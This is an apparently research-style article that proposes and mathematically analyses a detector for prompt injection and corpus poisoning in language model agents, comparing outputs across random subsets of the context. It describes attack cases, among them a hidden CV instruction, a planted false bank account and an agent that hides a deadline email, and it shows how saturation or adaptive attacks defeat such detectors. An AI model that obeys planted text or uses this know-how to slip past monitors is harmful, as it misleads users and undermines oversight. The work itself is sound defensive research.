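# Detecting manipulated context in language model agents by comparing outputs across random subsets

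## The test and the argument behind it

Subset disagreement testing is a proposed way to detect manipulated text in the material a language model works from. A program runs the model several times on the same task, each time with a different random part of the material, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ by more than a set amount. The main candidates for the test are agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for instance to search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or make a payment. Agents take in a lot of text that neither their users nor their developers wrote, and an attacker may have written some of it.

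### How outsiders' text reaches an agent

A tool-using agent works in a loop, which *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes formally. The user gives a task, such as summarising the notes from a meeting and emailing them to a manager. At each step the language model writes some reasoning and an action, and the action may bring in new text, such as the body of an email or the contents of a web page. The program adds that text to the context, which is everything the model receives as input, and the model uses the enlarged context to produce its next action. After $t$ steps the context holds the pieces $C_1, \dots, C_t$, and whoever wrote any one of them has had a chance to influence every later action. In this scheme, a detector is a function that takes the agent's state at step $t$ and returns yes or no. If it returns yes, the program can halt the agent and warn the user.

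A language model has no internal mechanism for keeping the user's instructions separate from other people's text. David C explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database engine can keep commands separate from stored data, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text that gives the model instructions its user did not give. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model approves it.

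An attacker can poison a corpus without writing any instructions, by stating false facts where the model will find and repeat them. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried this by posting an article on a little-visited personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and cited a supposed contest in South Dakota. Germain describes the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both later described him as skilled at eating hot dogs, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

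Both kinds of attack can enter through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and a model answers from them. For example, Slack AI, a search assistant for workplace chat, answers employees' questions from messages and uploaded files in the firm's channels. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a system whose answers an attacker could steer by posting in a public channel. Here, *planted text* means any text in the context that an attacker wrote to change the model's output.

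Agents built on the strongest models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's chosen output or action occurs. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Each model's attack success rate was between 0.5% and 8.5%. The participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action to aim for, so these rates are closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use.

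Some newer models resist attacks much better, though the success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In September 2026 Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark built from attacks in competitions of this kind. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. Against most models from other developers, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competitions, held further rounds through August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty, sponsored by several developers, for attacks on agents in production.

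### The procedure

Most detectors look for signs of an attack in the text itself. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PISanitizer* that detectors designed for short inputs tend to miss an instruction planted in a long context, because it is a very small part of the whole. In the *AgentWatcher* experiments, a detector called PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 22% to 6% for one attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, but only from 86% to 80% when the task was to summarise long reports. The two settings differ in more than length, so length may not explain all of the gap. Corpus poisoning is even harder to catch for a detector that searches for instructions, because the planted text can be a false claim, such as one about hot dogs, with no instruction in it.

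Subset disagreement testing disregards what the text looks like and measures its effect on the output. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the context into $n$ segments. A segment is one unit that the program keeps or drops whole, such as a passage, an email or a tool result.
2. Draw $T$ random subsets of $m$ segments each, with every possible set of $m$ equally likely. The user's task and the developer's own instructions stay in place for every run.
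3. Run the model on each subset and record the output $y_i$. For an agent this is the action it would take next, which the program records without carrying it out.
4. Compute the subset disagreement $D$, the degree to which the outputs differ in meaning or action.
5. Raise an alarm if $D$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The simplest choice for $D$ is the share of pairs of runs that disagree:

$$D = \frac{2}{T(T-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j),$$

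where $d$ is 0 if two outputs mean the same thing or amount to the same action, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a user asks an office assistant which bank account to pay a supplier's invoice into. The context holds 20 emails. Many give the genuine account number, but one, from an attacker, gives a false one. The program draws eight subsets of ten emails each, three of which happen to include the attacker's email. If the model gives the false number whenever that email is present, three outputs contain the false number and five the genuine one. Of the 28 pairs of outputs, 15 differ, so $D = 15/28 \approx 0.54$. With a threshold of 0.3, the program raises an alarm.

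The test needs the random subsets. *When Context Bites* (2026) suggests that asking the same question several times over the full context and looking for inconsistent answers would tend to flag clean contexts instead of poisoned ones. Its experiments sampled ten outputs from each context in a RAG system, and the outputs from poisoned contexts were more similar to one another than those from clean contexts. The model also assigned higher probability to the words it produced from poisoned contexts. Effective planted text makes the model consistent, so a test has to remove that text in some runs to produce a contrast.

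The test therefore detects influence on the model's outputs, which planted text may not have. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note from the Illinois iSchool, separates three things a model may do with a planted instruction: carry it out, process it as ordinary data, or ignore it. If the model ignores the instruction, the outputs may well agree, and the test will then raise no alarm even though the context contains an attack. This is a miss under the definition in *AgentWatcher*, which requires a detector to report whether malicious instructions are present. It hardly matters on this occasion to a user who only wants the invoice paid correctly, but the same text might work at the agent's next step.

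The threshold $\tau$ also affects the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean contexts that the test flags. Lowering $\tau$ to catch more attacks can only raise this rate. An agent that handles 1,000 clean contexts a day at a false alarm rate of 2% stops 20 times a day when there is no attack. To measure the rate fairly, an experimenter must put clean contexts through exactly the same process as attacked ones. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), an attack study on medical abstracts and program code, the detector receives clean inputs with the same format, prompt and decision rule as attacked inputs, but without the inserted text.

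### Three uses of the same runs

The eight outputs about the invoice have uses beyond triggering an alarm. The program could return the most common answer, as a family of voting defences does. It could also look for the segment responsible for the false account. The planted email appears in all three runs that produced that account and in none of the other five, and attribution methods build on contrasts like this. Geng and colleagues sort existing defences into prevention, detection and attribution. Voting falls roughly under prevention, the alarm under detection and the search for the responsible segment under attribution.

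They succeed and fail under different conditions. The table below uses the same invoice example and varies only how many of the eight runs include the planted email.

| Runs containing the planted email | Disagreement $D$ | Alarm at $\tau = 0.3$ | Result of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | no | genuine account |
| 1 | 0.25 | no | genuine account |
| 3 | 0.54 | yes | genuine account |
| 4 | 0.57 | yes | tie |
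| 6 | 0.43 | yes | false account |
| 7 | 0.25 | no | false account |
| 8 | 0.00 | no | false account |

With six runs affected, the alarm still works but the vote returns the attacker's answer. With one run affected, the alarm doesn't go off, and the consequences are worse than they look in the table. A voting system still gives the genuine account because it answers from the subsets, but a system that uses the runs only as an alarm goes on to act on the full context, including the planted email. The bottom row shows saturation, where planted text appears in nearly every subset drawn and both the alarm and the vote fail.

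Few studies test the alarm by itself. Experiments on voting measure whether the final answer is right. *AttnTrace* uses random subsets of the context to work out which text caused an output that someone has already recognised as bad. Both kinds of result are indirect evidence about the alarm. They can show, for example, that planted text stops influencing the output when the program removes it, without showing how often clean contexts would set off the alarm.

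### The argument in four premises

The case for the alarm rests on four claims.

1. On a clean context, outputs from different subsets agree.
2. Planted text changes the output on some subsets and leaves it alone on others.
3. A program can measure the difference.
4. An attacker cannot remove the difference cheaply.

If clean contexts give stable outputs, false alarms are rare. If an attack splits the runs and the program can measure the split, the alarm catches the attack. If evading the test takes attackers too much effort, the alarm should keep working once they know about it. These four conditions are factual claims about models, texts and attackers, and the following sections test each one.

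Outputs are stable on clean contexts only when the information they depend on is repeated. The invoice example assumed that many emails gave the genuine account number, so that every subset contained it. If only one of the twenty emails had given it, half of the possible ten-email subsets would have lacked it, and the model would have had to guess, decline or ask. For some tasks, the output changes with the subset even when the context is clean. For example, a translation of ten customer reviews differs from a translation of ten others whether or not anyone has planted anything.

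For planted text to affect some subsets and spare others, it must be strong enough to change the output when present and rare enough to be absent from a fair number of draws. These conditions are in tension, so the test depends heavily on how many segments the attacker controls. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the attacker controlled a fixed portion of a single source, such as one email or one file, which suits the test. The agent model in *AgentWatcher* allows malicious instructions in several pieces of the context at once. For a given number of planted segments, the chance that some draws include planted text and others do not can be calculated by counting.

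Comparing outputs is harder than the 0-or-1 distance in the formula suggests, because many attacks aim to leave the visible answer looking normal. To succeed in the competition, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any trace of it out of the final reply. In one scenario, an assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and gives the user an ordinary-looking inbox summary that omits it. A program that compared only the wording of the replies could easily miss this, but comparing tool calls would reveal a clear difference.

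Manipulation can also be hard to detect by comparing long outputs. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined agents that write research reports from web sources. It paired each successfully poisoned report with the clean report the same system wrote for the same query. By two standard measures of similarity in meaning, these pairs were more alike than pairs of clean reports on the same topic, because the attack added or altered only a small amount of content. This baseline is loose because the clean reports answered different queries, but the result is still strong evidence against scoring whole reports for overall similarity. It does not show whether comparing particular claims or recommendations would detect the change.

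The fourth premise concerns the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the planted text against it. Against the subset test, such an attacker would try to make the outputs agree. Results from other defences suggest that this could work. Dziemian and colleagues note that recent adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Anthropic evaluated its model Claude Opus 5 against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on earlier Claude models, and the attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts across 40 coding scenarios. A stronger version, trained for longer on a more varied set of attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model. Anthropic regards the second set-up as far more generous to the attacker than real conditions, since the attacker trained on the scenarios used in the evaluation and had 200 attempts at each.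 Neither run involved a subset test, but a high detection rate against attackers unaware of such a test is not evidence for the fourth premise.

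## The chance that random subsets expose planted text

Under a few simplifying assumptions, the chance that random subsets expose planted text can be calculated by counting alone. It depends on how many segments the context has, how many the attacker controls and how many go into each subset. It also depends on whether the program compares the subsets' outputs with the output from the full context.

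### Counting the clean subsets

Suppose that $r$ of the $n$ segments contain planted text and that the program draws $m$ different segments at random. It can do this in $\binom{n}{m}$ ways, the number of ways to choose $m$ things from $n$. A clean subset contains no planted text, so all of its $m$ segments come from the $n-r$ that the attacker did not touch. There are $\binom{n-r}{m}$ such subsets. Since every subset is equally likely, the chance of drawing a clean one is

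$$p = \frac{\binom{n-r}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}.$$

If the attacker controls more than $n-m$ segments, no clean subset exists and $p = 0$. When $r$ is small, $p$ is close to $(1-m/n)^r$, because a subset omits each planted segment with probability $1-m/n$ and must omit all $r$ to be clean. In the invoice example, with 20 emails, one of them planted, and ten in each subset, $p$ is 1/2. With two planted emails it would be 0.24, and with five it would be 0.016.

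*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) uses the same formula for a defence that protects an agent's long-term memory by voting over random subsets of its entries. In a simulation of 300,000 draws, the share of subsets containing planted entries matched the formula to within 0.0006. This match is expected because the program does the sampling itself. For the same reason, once planted text is in the pool, a high search ranking does not make it more likely to enter a subset.

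This changes if the program favours some segments over others. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) analyses a scheme that gives each document a weight and draws documents independently, with probability proportional to weight. If planted documents hold a share $\eta$ of the total weight, then $p = (1-\eta)^m$. For subsets of five, $p$ is 0.59 when planted documents hold 10% of the weight and 0.17 when they hold 30%. Weighting therefore helps if more trustworthy documents get higher weights, but does harm if an attacker can raise the weights of planted documents. The rest of this section assumes equal weights.

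### The probability of an alarm

Take an ideal case. Every tainted subset, meaning one that contains planted text, gives the attacker's output, and every clean subset gives the normal output. The program draws $T$ subsets independently and raises an alarm at any disagreement among them. It stays silent only if all $T$ subsets are clean, which has probability $p^T$, or all are tainted, which has probability $(1-p)^T$. Both cannot happen at once, so

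$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1 - p^T - (1-p)^T.$$

The derivative of the alarm probability with respect to $p$ is $T\left[(1-p)^{T-1} - p^{T-1}\right]$. It is positive below $p = 1/2$ and negative above it, so the alarm probability peaks when half of all possible subsets are clean. With ten draws, the peak is $1 - 2/1024$, or about 0.998.

The same mathematics appears in group testing, which Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett trace in *Group Testing* (2019) to the screening of American conscripts for syphilis in the 1940s. A laboratory mixes blood from many soldiers, and the pool tests positive if at least one sample shows signs of the disease. If the average pool contains far too few or far too many positive samples, nearly every test gives the same result and the laboratory learns little. *On the All-Or-Nothing Behavior of Bernoulli Group Testing* (2020) uses a design in which each pool is positive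 with probability exactly 1/2, which makes each result as informative as possible. One positive pool is enough to show that someone has the disease, because the laboratory knows what a positive result means. A program that compares model outputs, however, cannot tell which output the attacker wanted, so it needs at least one subset that produces that output and one that does not.

Suppose a context has 100 segments and the detector draws ten random subsets of 50 segments each. If the attacker controls one segment, then $p = 0.5$ and the alarm probability is 0.998. If the attacker controls ten segments, $p$ falls to about 0.0006 and the alarm probability to about 0.006, because nearly every subset contains planted text and so nearly every run gives the attacker's output.

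Smaller subsets have the opposite problem, because they often miss an attacker who controls few segments. With five segments in each subset, $p$ is 0.58 when the attacker controls ten segments, and the alarm probability is about 0.995. When the attacker controls only one segment, $p$ is 0.95. All ten subsets are then clean about 60% of the time, so the alarm probability is only 0.40. Raising it to 0.99 would take about 90 subsets, since $0.95^{90} \approx 0.0099$.

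### The conflict over subset size

The conflict follows from the approximation for $p$, under which half of the subsets are clean when $m \approx n(1 - 2^{-1/r})$. For a context of 100 segments, $m$ is 50 when one segment is planted and about seven when ten are. But the program doesn't know $r$, which the attacker can choose.

One response is to use an intermediate subset size. Ten subsets of 16 segments give an alarm probability of just over 0.82, whether one segment is planted or ten. Drawing 27 subsets instead raises the probability to 0.99 in both cases. Another response is to draw subsets of two sizes, so that each size covers the attacks that the other tends to miss. Five subsets of 50 segments and five subsets of 5 give an alarm probability of 0.98 for one planted segment and 0.99 for ten, still with only ten model runs.

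These figures count any disagreement as an alarm. A program that has to tolerate some disagreement on clean contexts needs a higher threshold, which can cause it to miss planted text. With ten runs and a threshold of 0.3 on the share of disagreeing pairs, a single odd output gives $D = 9/45 = 0.2$ and no alarm. If the runs split between two outputs, each output must appear at least twice to raise an alarm.

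| Ten subsets | One planted segment, any disagreement | Ten planted segments, any disagreement | One planted segment, $D > 0.3$ | Ten planted segments, $D > 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 50 | 0.998 | 0.006 | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
| All of 16 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| All of 5 | 0.40 | 0.995 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Five of 50, five of 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The mixed design has a drawback that the table doesn't show. When only one segment of a clean context contains the answer, a run given five segments is unlikely to produce the same output as a run given 50, and the difference causes a false alarm.

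### Adding the full-context run

So far the program has compared subsets only with one another. In the invoice example, it missed the attack when fewer than two of the eight subsets contained the planted email, although the full context always contained it.

The remedy costs at most one more run. Let $y_0$ be the output from the full context, which is the action the agent would take without the test. The program can measure the share of subset outputs that differ from it:

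$$D_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} d(y_0, y_i).$$

With one tainted subset out of eight, seven outputs differ from $y_0$, so $D_0 = 0.875$. With no tainted subsets, $D_0 = 1$. Detectors for manipulated images already work this way. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of them that covers one region at a time and compares each resulting prediction with the prediction for the whole image.

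In the ideal case, the full-context run removes one of the two ways to miss an attack, because subsets that are all clean disagree with the full context. The attack is then missed only if every subset is tainted, so the alarm probability becomes $1-(1-p)^T$. For one planted segment and subsets of five, the probability rises from 0.40 to within about $10^{-13}$ of 1.

This also changes the tradeoff over subset size. The new alarm probability always rises with $p$, and $p$ rises as subsets shrink. Based on counting alone, the smallest subsets are therefore best, down to a single segment at a time. The only reason to use larger subsets is that, on clean contexts, the model needs enough material to give its normal output.

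The full-context run matters even more when planted text acts jointly, that is, when it changes the output only if several parts in different segments are present together. Suppose an attack has three parts, spread over three of the 100 segments, and has no effect unless the model sees all of them. A subset of five contains all three with probability

$$\frac{5 \cdot 4 \cdot 3}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98} \approx 0.00006.$$

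Over ten draws, the chance that at least one subset gives the attacker's output is about 0.0006. The subsets therefore almost always agree on the normal output, while the full context gives the attacker's. Larger subsets help somewhat. A subset of 50 contains all three parts 12% of the time, which raises the probability of an alarm over ten draws to 0.73. Comparing the subset outputs with the full-context output $y_0$ detects the attack at any reasonable subset size, because a subset that lacks even one part gives the normal output, which differs from $y_0$.

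A clean context can produce this pattern too. If a correct answer requires the model to combine facts from three emails, most small subsets will lack at least one of them, and their outputs will differ from the output for the full context. Counting the subsets whose outputs differ therefore cannot distinguish this case from a three-part attack.

The two measures also need separate thresholds. When six of the eight invoice subsets contain the planted email, the pairwise measure $D$ is 0.43 but $D_0$ is only 0.25, because only two outputs differ from the full-context output. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore detect this case only with $D$. A program can compute both measures from the same runs.

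### A one-sided guarantee

Comparison with the full context supports a guarantee that does not need the ideal case. Suppose that

1. all clean subsets give the same output, $y^*$;
2. the full-context output $y_0$ differs from $y^*$;
3. the program draws at least one clean subset.

Then at least one subset output differs from $y_0$, because the clean subset that the program drew gives $y^*$, and $y^*$ is not $y_0$.

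The proof assumes nothing about the tainted subsets. An attacker may know every detail of the test and write anything in the planted segments, but none of that text reaches the model in a clean run. If the first two conditions hold, the probability of some disagreement is therefore at least $1-(1-p)^T$. This guarantee limits misses but not false alarms. A clean context may also produce disagreement, so an alarm does not prove an attack. It also does not show which output to trust, a limitation that Zhou and colleagues note for the image detectors as well.

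Computer vision had guarantees of this form several years earlier, for attacks that alter one patch of an image. *PatchGuard++* (2021) moves a mask across the features that a classifier extracts from the image and treats inconsistent predictions as a sign of attack. For an image that passes a check beforehand, the system either gives the correct label or raises an alert, whatever the attacker does within the patch. The masks cover every possible position of the patch, so at least one must hide it. Random subsets are not certain to leave out the planted text, so the third condition holds only with some probability.

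**Agreement among clean subsets.** The first condition is the most demanding, and it is a little stronger than detection requires. If the model gives the genuine account number on some clean subsets and answers that it cannot tell on others, both outputs still differ from the attacker's account number, so any clean draw will expose the attack. The guarantee fails when a clean subset can produce the output the attacker wants.

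*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for images. If the classifier gives the true label when a mask covers the patch, then under a successful attack the label for the whole image must differ from the label for at least one masked version. If the classifier gives a wrong label under that mask, all the labels can match. In one example, the classifier reads a 50 km/h speed limit sign correctly when the image is whole but as 100 km/h under some masks. An attacker can alter the sign so that the classifier reads 100 km/h in the whole image and every masked version.

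The 2025 experiments exploited this weakness by using patches 32 pixels wide to attack images that had at least one masked version with a wrong label. On two general photograph collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the difference disappeared for almost all of these images. On a collection of traffic signs, which the classifier labels more accurately, it disappeared for more than a quarter. This evidence is indirect because the experiments tested patches on images rather than instructions in emails, but the same reasoning applies. Disagreement on clean contexts causes false alarms and also gives an attacker target outputs that the comparison cannot expose.

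Zhou and colleagues respond with a detector that also warns when the classifier gives a masked version the same label as the whole image but with low confidence. This extends the guarantee to many images whose masked versions disagree, but it also causes warnings for some harmless images with low confidence.

How often language models meet the first condition depends on the task. Sharma found that the share of correct answers to ordinary company-policy questions fell from 90% to 85% when the agent answered from random subsets of its memory. The loss is modest, but the 85% counts only answers that won a vote among the subsets, so individual subsets could have disagreed more often without changing the winner.

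The second condition, that the planted text changes the output, fails when the model ignores that text, which does little harm at that step. The condition covers only whether the output changes, not whether it is correct. If the clean emails all repeat an outdated account number, every subset may agree on it and the payment will still go to the wrong account. The model may also give a wrong output on the full context before any attack. In the 2025 image study, the classifier mislabeled 8,751 photographs, and only one of them received the true label under every mask, so the simple form of the guarantee covered almost none of these cases.

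**At least one clean draw.** The third condition is the only one that a program can secure by spending more on model runs, and even then only for an assumed maximum $r$. The required number of draws for a miss probability of at most $\delta$ is

$$T \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With ten planted segments out of 100 and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives six draws for subsets of five and about 7,760 for subsets of 50.

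Instead of relying on chance, a program could in principle try every possible removal. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this for a related problem, in which an attacker adds text to a harmful request so that a safety filter will pass it. The method erases words or parts of words in every way that the assumed attack size allows, and runs the filter on the prompt and each shortened version. One of these versions is the original request, so the method is certain to catch the attack if the filter would catch the original request on its own.

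The number of versions to check grows very quickly when the added text can be anywhere. There are about 17 trillion ways to remove ten segments from 100. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random sample of the shortened prompts, which gives up the certificate. Checking a 30% sample detected more than 90% of the prompts from one automated attack. This supports sampling as a practical substitute, but the attack was not designed to evade sampling. A safety filter also judges each version by itself, while the subset test has to compare outputs.

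### Saturation

Comparing the subsets' outputs with the full context's output does not help with saturation, because the full context also produces the attacker's output. With ten subsets of 50 segments, the chance of drawing at least one subset without planted text falls below one half once the attacker controls four of the 100 segments. With ten subsets of five, the attacker needs to control 41 segments to bring the chance below one half.

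Here $r$ is the number of planted segments, not documents or authors. If a program splits one long planted email into five passages and treats each as a segment, $r$ is 5. Keeping the email whole would bring $r$ back to 1. Finer splitting gives the program more segments to draw from, but it can also increase $r$.

Sharma's experiments show how sharply a defence can fail as the share of planted text in the pool grows. In each trial, the agent answered from five random subsets of five memory entries, and the system took a vote among the answers. With one planted entry among 20, three-quarters of the possible subsets contain no planted text, and the attacker's answer won 8.0% of the time. With three among 13, only about a fifth of the subsets are clean, and the attacker's answer won 92.7% of the time.

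These rates are for the vote, and the experiment did not test the alarm. The alarm can tolerate somewhat more planted text, because it needs only one clean subset, while the vote needs the normal answer to win. In the pool of 13, at least one of the five subsets is clean 66% of the time, so in the ideal case the alarm would go off in most of the trials, even though the attacker nearly always won the vote. The same gap appears in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose proof for a related defence requires more than half of all subsets to be clean. With two planted passages among eight and subsets of three, only 36% are clean, which is too few for the proof, but ten random draws would include a clean subset 99% of the time. Tan and colleagues accept that large-scale poisoning could get past their defence, but argue that it would be expensive for the attacker.

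Once saturation is complete, comparing the same outputs in a different way cannot help. Zhou and colleagues show this for image detectors. A rule that looks only at differences between labels cannot warn about an attacked image on which all predictions agree without also warning about every clean image on which they agree. The program then needs other evidence, such as who wrote each segment. Sharma's system attaches a cryptographic signature to every memory entry that arrives through the proper route and ignores the rest. This cut the success rate of unsigned entries from between 93% and 100% to zero, however many the attacker inserted. It did not protect against entries that a legitimate user had written with bad intent.

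### Planted text that works only some of the time

The ideal case assumed that planted text takes effect whenever the model sees it. Suppose instead that a tainted subset gives the attacker's output with probability $a$, independently in each run, and the normal output otherwise. The chance that a random subset leads to the attacker's output is then $q = a(1-p)$, and the alarm probability for subsets compared with one another becomes

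$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1 - q^T - (1-q)^T.$$

In the worst of the earlier examples, with ten planted segments and ten subsets of 50, the alarm probability was 0.006. If $a = 0.8$, $q$ is just under 0.8 and the alarm probability rises to 0.89. Almost every subset still contains planted text, but the text fails in about a fifth of the runs, and those failures provide the contrast that clean subsets were too rare to provide. When few subsets contain planted text, its unreliability lowers the alarm probability. With one planted segment and subsets of five, the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.34 because even fewer runs show the attack.

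Adding the full-context run removes this second effect. When the full context gives the attacker's output, the chance that at least one subset disagrees with it is $1 - [a(1-p)]^T$. This chance is lowest at $a = 1$, where it equals the bound from the one-sided guarantee. All else being equal, the test is therefore least likely to catch planted text that is fully reliable.

A single value of $a$ is still a simplification, because the effect of planted text may depend on how much of it the subset contains and how much other material surrounds it. In group testing, Aldridge and colleagues model a similar effect by letting the probability of a positive result depend on the size of the pool and the number of defective items in it. They give the example of healthy blood diluting an infected sample until the test misses it. If clean segments dilute planted text in a similar way, the text will have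 a stronger effect in small subsets than in the full context, and $a$ will change with $m$.

With ten planted segments and subsets of 50, the formula gives an alarm probability below one half only when the attack's reliability, $a$, exceeds about 0.93. The planted entries in Sharma's experiments misled an undefended agent in 93% to 100% of scenarios, so attacks of roughly that strength exist. However, an attack's success rate across scenarios can differ from its success rate over repeated runs on one scenario. An attack that always works on most questions and never works on the rest would raise no alarm on the questions where it works.

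## What statistical resampling theory guarantees

The counts in the previous section show how often random subsets leave out planted text, but choosing the threshold $\tau$ also requires knowing how much disagreement to expect when nothing is wrong. Statisticians have long recomputed results on random parts of their data, and they can use the variation between those results to build tests with a proven error rate. *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling* (Politis, Romano and Wolf, 2001) cites a 1946 proposal to use subsamples in research on crop yields. If the theorems behind these tests applied to an agent's context, a program could choose $\tau$ from the context itself. Most of them do not apply, although some weaker results do.

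### How subsampling works

Suppose an analyst records the incomes of 1,000 households chosen at random from a city and computes the average. Another 1,000 households would have given a slightly different average. To state a margin of error, the analyst needs the sampling distribution, which describes how the average varies across samples of 1,000, but has only one sample.

Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, proved that recomputing the statistic on subsets of the sample recovers this distribution. Let $\hat\theta_n$ be the statistic on all $n$ observations and $\hat\theta_{m,i}$ the same statistic on the $i$-th subset of size $m$. The method estimates the chance that the scaled error is at most $x$ by

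$$L(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_m(\hat\theta_{m,i} - \hat\theta_n) \le x\}, \qquad N = \binom{n}{m}.$$

The factor $s_m$ corrects for the greater variability of small samples. For an average, it is $\sqrt{m}$. When there are too many subsets to try, a random selection is enough.

The method works because households picked at random from a random sample are themselves a random sample of the city. Each subset therefore gives a result that a real survey of $m$ households could have produced. Extending this to a survey of $n$ households requires three conditions. The scaled statistic must have a limit distribution, meaning that its distribution settles towards a fixed one as samples grow. The subset size $m$ must grow without bound, so that the subsets are large enough to approximate that limit. The ratio $m/n$ must go to zero, so that the full-sample result has a small error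 compared with the subsets and can stand in for the unknown true value.

The better-known alternative is the bootstrap, which draws $n$ observations from the sample with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It treats the sample as if it were the whole population. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) describes a standard case where this fails. An analyst has numbers drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown upper limit, and estimates the limit by the largest number observed. That number almost surely falls a little short of the limit. But a bootstrap sample contains the largest original observation with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as $n$ grows. In those samples the apparent error is exactly zero, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

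A subset drawn without replacement contains the largest observation with probability $m/n$. Under the conditions of the theorem, this probability goes to zero and subsampling gives the right answer. With half-size subsets it would stay at 50%, so the condition on $m/n$ is essential here. A single fully effective planted segment resembles the largest observation because it determines the result whenever it is present.

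Subsampling becomes accurate more slowly than the bootstrap when both work. According to Horowitz, its error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, while the bootstrap's shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data with subsampling and at most four times as much with the bootstrap.

### Segments are not a random sample

Applying the theorem to an agent means treating the segments as observations and the model's output as the statistic. The basic version of the theorem requires observations that are independent and come from a single distribution. The twenty emails in the invoice example might include an invoice, a newsletter, a calendar reply and a long argument about a delivery date. Ten of them chosen at random are not independent draws from a single distribution of emails, and the output they produce is not evidence about how the model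 would behave on another inbox.

Statisticians have relaxed these requirements for time series, such as daily temperatures, in which each observation depends on earlier ones. Politis and colleagues use only runs of consecutive observations, because a scattered subset would break up the dependence between neighbours. For 20 emails and subsets of ten, this leaves 11 possible subsets instead of 184,756. Ten of those 11 contain the tenth email but only one contains the first, so an attacker who could influence where an email appeared would prefer the middle of the inbox. Scattered random subsets treat every position equally, which is better for security, but the theorem for time series doesn't cover them.

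Even with consecutive runs, the dependence between observations must fade as the gap between them grows. *Subsampling weakly dependent times series and application to extremes* (Doukhan, Prohl and Robert, 2010) defines a series as weakly dependent if the covariance between suitable functions of its past and future goes to zero as the gap between them widens. An agent's context may not have this property. The model chooses each tool call after reading everything so far, so a sentence it reads at step 2 may determine which web page it opens at step 40. Email threads have a similar structure because each reply quotes the messages before it.

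Some theorems allow dependence that fades very slowly. *On the Validity of Resampling Methods under Long Memory* (Bai and Taqqu, 2015) studies series whose correlations shrink so slowly that their sum over all gaps is infinite. The block bootstrap, which cuts the series into blocks and pastes them together in random order, can fail on such data because the rearrangement destroys the dependence. Subsampling on intact blocks still works if the dependence between two blocks, averaged over the distance between them, goes to zero. Bai and Taqqu prove that this condition holds whenever $m/n$ goes to zero, but only for series obtained by applying a fixed function to a Gaussian process with certain correlations. An agent's context comes from many authors and from the model's own choices, and there is no comparable formula from which to derive a bound on the dependence.

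The theorems also describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit, while a context may hold 20 or 100 segments. One step in the proof by Politis and colleagues shows how much this matters. For independent observations, it bounds the chance that the average of a yes-or-no result over all subsets misses its population value by $t$ or more. The bound is

$$2\exp\left(-2\lfloor n/m \rfloor t^2\right),$$

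where $\lfloor n/m \rfloor$ is the number of subsets that fit into the data without overlapping. For 100 segments and subsets of 50, that number is 2. The margin of error at 95% confidence is then 0.96, for a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1. There are about $10^{29}$ such subsets, and running the model on all of them would not improve the bound, because they all reuse the same 100 segments. With subsets of five, 20 fit without overlap and the margin falls to 0.30, which is usable but still wide. And all of this assumes independent segments.

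### Attackers can choose the worst case

Even if the segments were independent and plentiful, the usual guarantee would be too weak because it is pointwise. For each fixed source of data, the error becomes small once $n$ is large enough, but how large $n$ must be depends on the source. An attacker can look at the size of the context, then choose text for which that size is too small. Security requires a uniform guarantee, in which a single $n$ is enough for every source under consideration.

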